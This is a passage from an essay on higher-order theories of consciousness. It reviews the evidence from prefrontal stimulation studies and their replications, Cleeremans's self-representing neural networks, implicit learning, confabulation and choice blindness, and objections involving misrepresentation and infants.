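Related experiments test whether the further judgement affects anything else. *Dissociating Perceptual Confidence from Discrimination Accuracy* matched accuracy while confidence differed, and found that the difference in confidence had no influence on working memory. If confidence depends on the higher-order stage, people can apparently hold information in memory equally well regardless of that stage's judgement. This fits the idea that information can be widely usable without being conscious, although being less confident is not the same as being unaware.

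### Disturbing the prefrontal cortex

Brain scans cannot show whether prefrontal activity contributes to awareness or merely accompanies it. In 2010, Elisabeth Rounis and colleagues therefore used rapid magnetic pulses to suppress activity in the prefrontal cortex on both sides. They gave each side 300 pulses over 20 seconds. After the pulses stopped, they tested people on displays of shapes, adjusting the contrast to keep accuracy near 75 per cent. People also rated each display as clear or unclear.

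Rounis and colleagues measured how well these ratings separated right answers from wrong ones, which is called metacognitive sensitivity. Suppose two people each get 75 of 100 trials right and rate 50 as clear. The first is right on 48 of the 50 clear trials and 27 of the 50 unclear ones, while the second is right on 38 of the clear trials and 37 of the unclear ones. They are equally accurate and equally likely to rate a trial as clear, but the first person's ratings are far more informative. The team found that the pulses reduced this sensitivity.

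Bor, Schwartzman and colleagues (2017), in *Theta-burst transcranial magnetic stimulation to the prefrontal or parietal cortex*, tried to reproduce the result in two experiments and found no impairment in either. For the first, they recruited 90 people and compared pulses over prefrontal and parietal areas with pulses over the top of the head. In the second, they gave each person both prefrontal and control stimulation, as in the original study, which had used a sham procedure as the control.

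Part of the disagreement concerns which data to include. The analysis converts percentages into z-scores, which change very quickly near 0 and 100 per cent. An increase from 95 to 99 per cent raises z by 0.68, compared with 0.10 for an increase from 50 to 54 per cent. A few unusual answers can therefore change the result a lot. Bor's team excluded people with such extreme scores. The same rule would have kept only 7 of the 20 people in the original study. When the team put the excluded data back, they found a significant impairment, but they considered this result invalid.

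This makes the original result doubtful but doesn't show that the prefrontal cortex has no role. After exclusions, the first replication had only 12 people in its main prefrontal group and 12 in the control group, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. Members of the original team criticised the replication, and Bor's laboratory answered in *Response to Ruby et al*. *Perceptual metacognition of human faces* later reported that the lateral prefrontal cortex helps people judge their own perception of faces. But Martin, Lane and Hsu (2022), planning another test in *Prefrontal-Parietal-cTBS Effects on Metacognitive Awareness*, still described the evidence from stimulation as inconsistent.

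Morales and Lau (2018), in *The Neural Correlates of Consciousness*, also cite a study in which patients with prefrontal damage could still do the visual task, but their ability to judge their own accuracy fell by about half. The study had only seven such patients. Morales and Lau argue that larger effects are unlikely because prefrontal neurons take part in many tasks and the brain can reorganise after damage. Both points are reasonable, but they make it harder to say what result would count against the theory. The BSPS review of Lau's 2022 book, *In Consciousness We Trust*, notes that he acknowledges flawed studies and failed replications.

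Even a reliable impairment would not show that the higher-order stage produces awareness, because a person could see the shapes as vividly as before but become worse at knowing when their answers were right. To show that, researchers would need to change what people experience as well as how accurately they judge their performance.

### Learning about one's own states

Axel Cleeremans thinks the brain learns to represent its own states. *Learning to be conscious*, by Cleeremans, Achoui and colleagues, proposes that the brain continually learns to describe its own activity to itself, without the person being aware of the process.

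The proposal distinguishes a link in the brain from a representation of that link. If neuron B becomes active whenever neuron A does, B can represent A's activity, but the fact that A and B go together exists only in the connection between them. A third neuron, C, could learn to represent the relationship, and other processes could then use it. Cleeremans and his co-authors quote Andy Clark and Annette Karmiloff-Smith, who wrote that implicit knowledge is in the system but is not yet knowledge "to the system".

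In one simulation by Cleeremans and his colleagues, an artificial neural network learned to recognise digits. A second network received the first network's internal activity and learned to bet high or low on whether the first network's answer was right. At the start, the first network chose among ten digits at random, so the second could succeed 90 per cent of the time by always betting low. Once the first network reaches 50 per cent accuracy, that strategy succeeds only half the time, and to do better the second network must learn which internal states go with right answers. The second network's performance fell as the first began to improve, and then recovered.

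Other simulations reproduced human results in which people performed well but bet badly, as GY did. These simulations show that a system can learn a task before it learns to judge its own performance, and that one part can work while the other fails. The second network only has to predict errors, so the simulations do not show that it makes anything conscious.

This account has a less tidy hierarchy than Rosenthal's. The states that represent other states may be anywhere in the brain, need not be thoughts, and can become automatic with practice. Learning can therefore remove things from awareness as well as add them. For example, skilled readers asked to count the Fs in a passage often miss those in "of", because they read the word automatically. Cleeremans's group suggest that representations of intermediate strength are the most likely to become conscious, since very weak ones have too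 little effect to need control and very strong ones can usually run without it. This is a useful account of why both hidden stimuli and well-practised habits can go unreported, but the group admit there is little direct evidence that the brain learns about itself.

### Rules that people use without stating them

In 1967, Arthur Reber asked people to memorise strings of letters generated by a set of rules, which he called an artificial grammar. He then told them that the strings had followed rules and asked them to sort new ones by whether they followed the same rules. They sorted better than chance but could not explain the rules. The letters were in plain view, so weak signals cannot explain why people failed to report what guided them.

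Reber concluded that people had learned the abstract rules unconsciously. A simpler explanation is that they had learned which letters go together. Suppose every string consists of T, then any number of Ss, then X. People who study TX, TSX and TSSX see the pairs TX, TS, SX and SS. Without knowing the rule, they can accept TSSSX because all its pairs are familiar and reject TXS because XS is new. Pierre Perruchet and Chantal Pacteau found in 1990 that people who had studied only pairs of letters could sort strings nearly as well as people who had studied whole strings.

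In 1994, David Shanks and Mark St. John concluded from such results that a test must meet two requirements to show that learning is unconscious. It must ask about the information that produced the behaviour, and it must be sensitive enough to detect whatever the person knows. Asking for the rules fails the first requirement if people used pairs of letters instead. An open question such as "How did you decide?" may fail the second, because people can leave out fragments they are unsure of or think irrelevant.

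Higher-order theories suggest a more limited claim, that someone who sorts a string of letters correctly may know that it seems right without knowing why. In 2005, Zoltan Dienes and Ryan Scott asked people whether each answer came from a guess, intuition, a rule or a memory. People answered better than chance even when they said they were guessing or relying on intuition. This suggests that they did not know the basis of those answers, but someone who used a half-remembered pair of letters might also call that intuition.

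Contextual cueing raises the same problem without any rules. In experiments that Marvin Chun and Yuhong Jiang introduced in 1998, people search for a T among many Ls. Some arrangements repeat, and people gradually find the T faster in those than in new ones. Yet when experimenters ask which arrangements are familiar, people often do little better than chance. In 2016, Shanks, Miguel Vadillo and their colleagues pooled the recognition tests from many such experiments. Most tests had found no significant knowledge of the arrangements, but together they showed that people recognised them slightly better than chance. Many of the tests had been too short or had too few participants to detect this.

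Experimenters had also compared average search times with individual recognition answers, the kind of comparison that caused problems in the priming studies. Meyen's *Missing Evidence for Implicit Recognition*, a preregistered reanalysis of 20 contextual cueing studies, converted both into measures of sensitivity. It found no evidence that search times contained more information than people's answers about which arrangements were old.

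That removes the main argument for a separate store of unconscious knowledge in these experiments. But a person could recognise an arrangement without realising that its familiarity made the search faster. Recognition tests cover only the arrangement, so testing a higher-order theory requires finding out what people know about its effect on them.

### Explaining one's own choices

In a 1977 paper on this kind of ignorance, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose pairs further to the right more often (12, 17, 31 and 40 per cent, from left to right). They attributed their choices to the quality of the stockings, and nearly all denied that position could have mattered.

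In another experiment, people memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", then named a detergent. Memorising these pairs roughly doubled the share of people who gave a related answer, such as "Tide", from 10 to 20 per cent. When asked why, people said things like "my mother uses it". Nisbett and Wilson argued that people cannot observe the causes of their choices and rely on common ideas about what usually causes them, so they often give the same explanations as an outsider would.

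Part of this evidence is weaker than it looks. If 10 per cent of people would have said "Tide" without the word pairs, about half of those who said it after the word pairs were not influenced by them. Some who mentioned their mothers may therefore have been right. The experimenters could detect the influence only by comparing groups, whereas each person knew only their own single answer. In the stockings experiment, the real cause of the shoppers' preference is also uncertain. They may have examined the stockings from left to right and preferred the last pair they examined, so when they denied that position mattered, they may have been answering a slightly different question.

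In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, the researchers used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only about a quarter of the swaps. Many described features of the face in front of them, and some praised features that the face they had chosen did not have, so those features could not have been the reason for their choice.

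This effect, called choice blindness, shows that people can sincerely explain a choice they did not make, so their explanation need not come from a record of the choice. It does not show that they were unaware of their reasons when they chose, because they might have known them and then forgotten, especially if the two faces seemed almost equally attractive. The experiments are much better evidence about how people construct explanations than about where the original reasons were in the brain.

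### When the highest state is wrong

A state that represents another state can misrepresent it. Suppose a person's visual areas represent green while their higher-order thought is "I am seeing red". Rosenthal says that the person would have an experience of red, because consciousness is a matter of how a person's mental life appears to them. He says the same if there is no visual state at all. Block objects that Rosenthal's theory then contradicts itself, because it explains a conscious state as one that the person has a thought about, and here that state does not exist.

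Rosenthal can reply that people can think about things that do not exist, and that his theory explains what it is like for the person even if the visual state is absent. This keeps the theory consistent, but the perception contributes little, since the thought alone is enough for the experience. Morales and Lau accept that some higher-order theories have this consequence. Michel's version reduces the problem because the pointer has no colour content of its own. If the address it points to contains green, the person should believe there is something green. The discriminator could still misclassify noise as a real signal, which might help to explain hallucinations.

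Misrepresentation is less of a problem for the proposal about levels than for a theory of experience. If visual areas represent green and the person sincerely says "red", their report reflects what is represented at the highest level, as the third claim predicts.

Another objection is that higher-order theories require too much of infants and animals. A newborn baby presumably feels pain, but it is hard to believe that the baby thinks "I am in pain". Rosenthal replies that the thought could be very simple, involving only a minimal idea of oneself. Lau's theory requires less, because an animal could have a mechanism that separates signals from noise without having any concept of a mind.

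There is some evidence that animals and young children keep track of what they know. Morales and Lau cite experiments in which researchers chemically silenced parts of the brain in rodents and monkeys. This changed the animals' confidence, as judged from their behaviour, but not their performance. Louise Goupil and colleagues found in 2016 that 20-month-old children were more likely to ask a parent for help when they did not know where a toy was hidden. A critic can say that the children were responding to difficulty without representing their own ignorance. Cleeremans's version may also have more trouble than Lau's with animals and young children, because it holds that awareness depends partly on learning to model other minds.

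Weakening the theory's requirements makes it easier to apply to a baby, but what it then requires is less like a representation of one's own states. The proposal can avoid this trade-off if it is only about report. A baby might feel pain without any higher-order state and still need one to tell somebody about it later.

### Everyday cases of not knowing why

The philosopher David Armstrong described a lorry driver who suddenly realises that he has been driving for miles without being aware of it. A higher-order theorist can plausibly say that the driver saw the road but did not represent himself as seeing it. A workspace theorist can say instead that other thoughts occupied the driver's workspace. He may also have been aware of the road and forgotten it.

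Forgetting where an idea came from is a better case for the higher-order reading. In 1976, an American judge ruled that George Harrison had subconsciously copied the song "He's So Fine" when he wrote "My Sweet Lord". If the judge was right, the melody was fully available to Harrison, who could sing it, change it and write words for it, but didn't know he was remembering it. A melody can be equally abstract and equally available to other processes whether someone remembers it or invents it, so the other readings do little to explain this mistake. Lau's theory is about perception, but a stage that identifies where signals come from could make the same kind of error about a memory.

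The shoppers who chose the last pair of stockings are another example. They saw the stockings, knew which pair they preferred and could report both, so on the other readings the highest level contained everything relevant. On the higher-order reading, that level represented the stockings and the preference but not the connection between them. The connection could work like the one between Cleeremans's neurons A and B, with no neuron C at any level to represent it.
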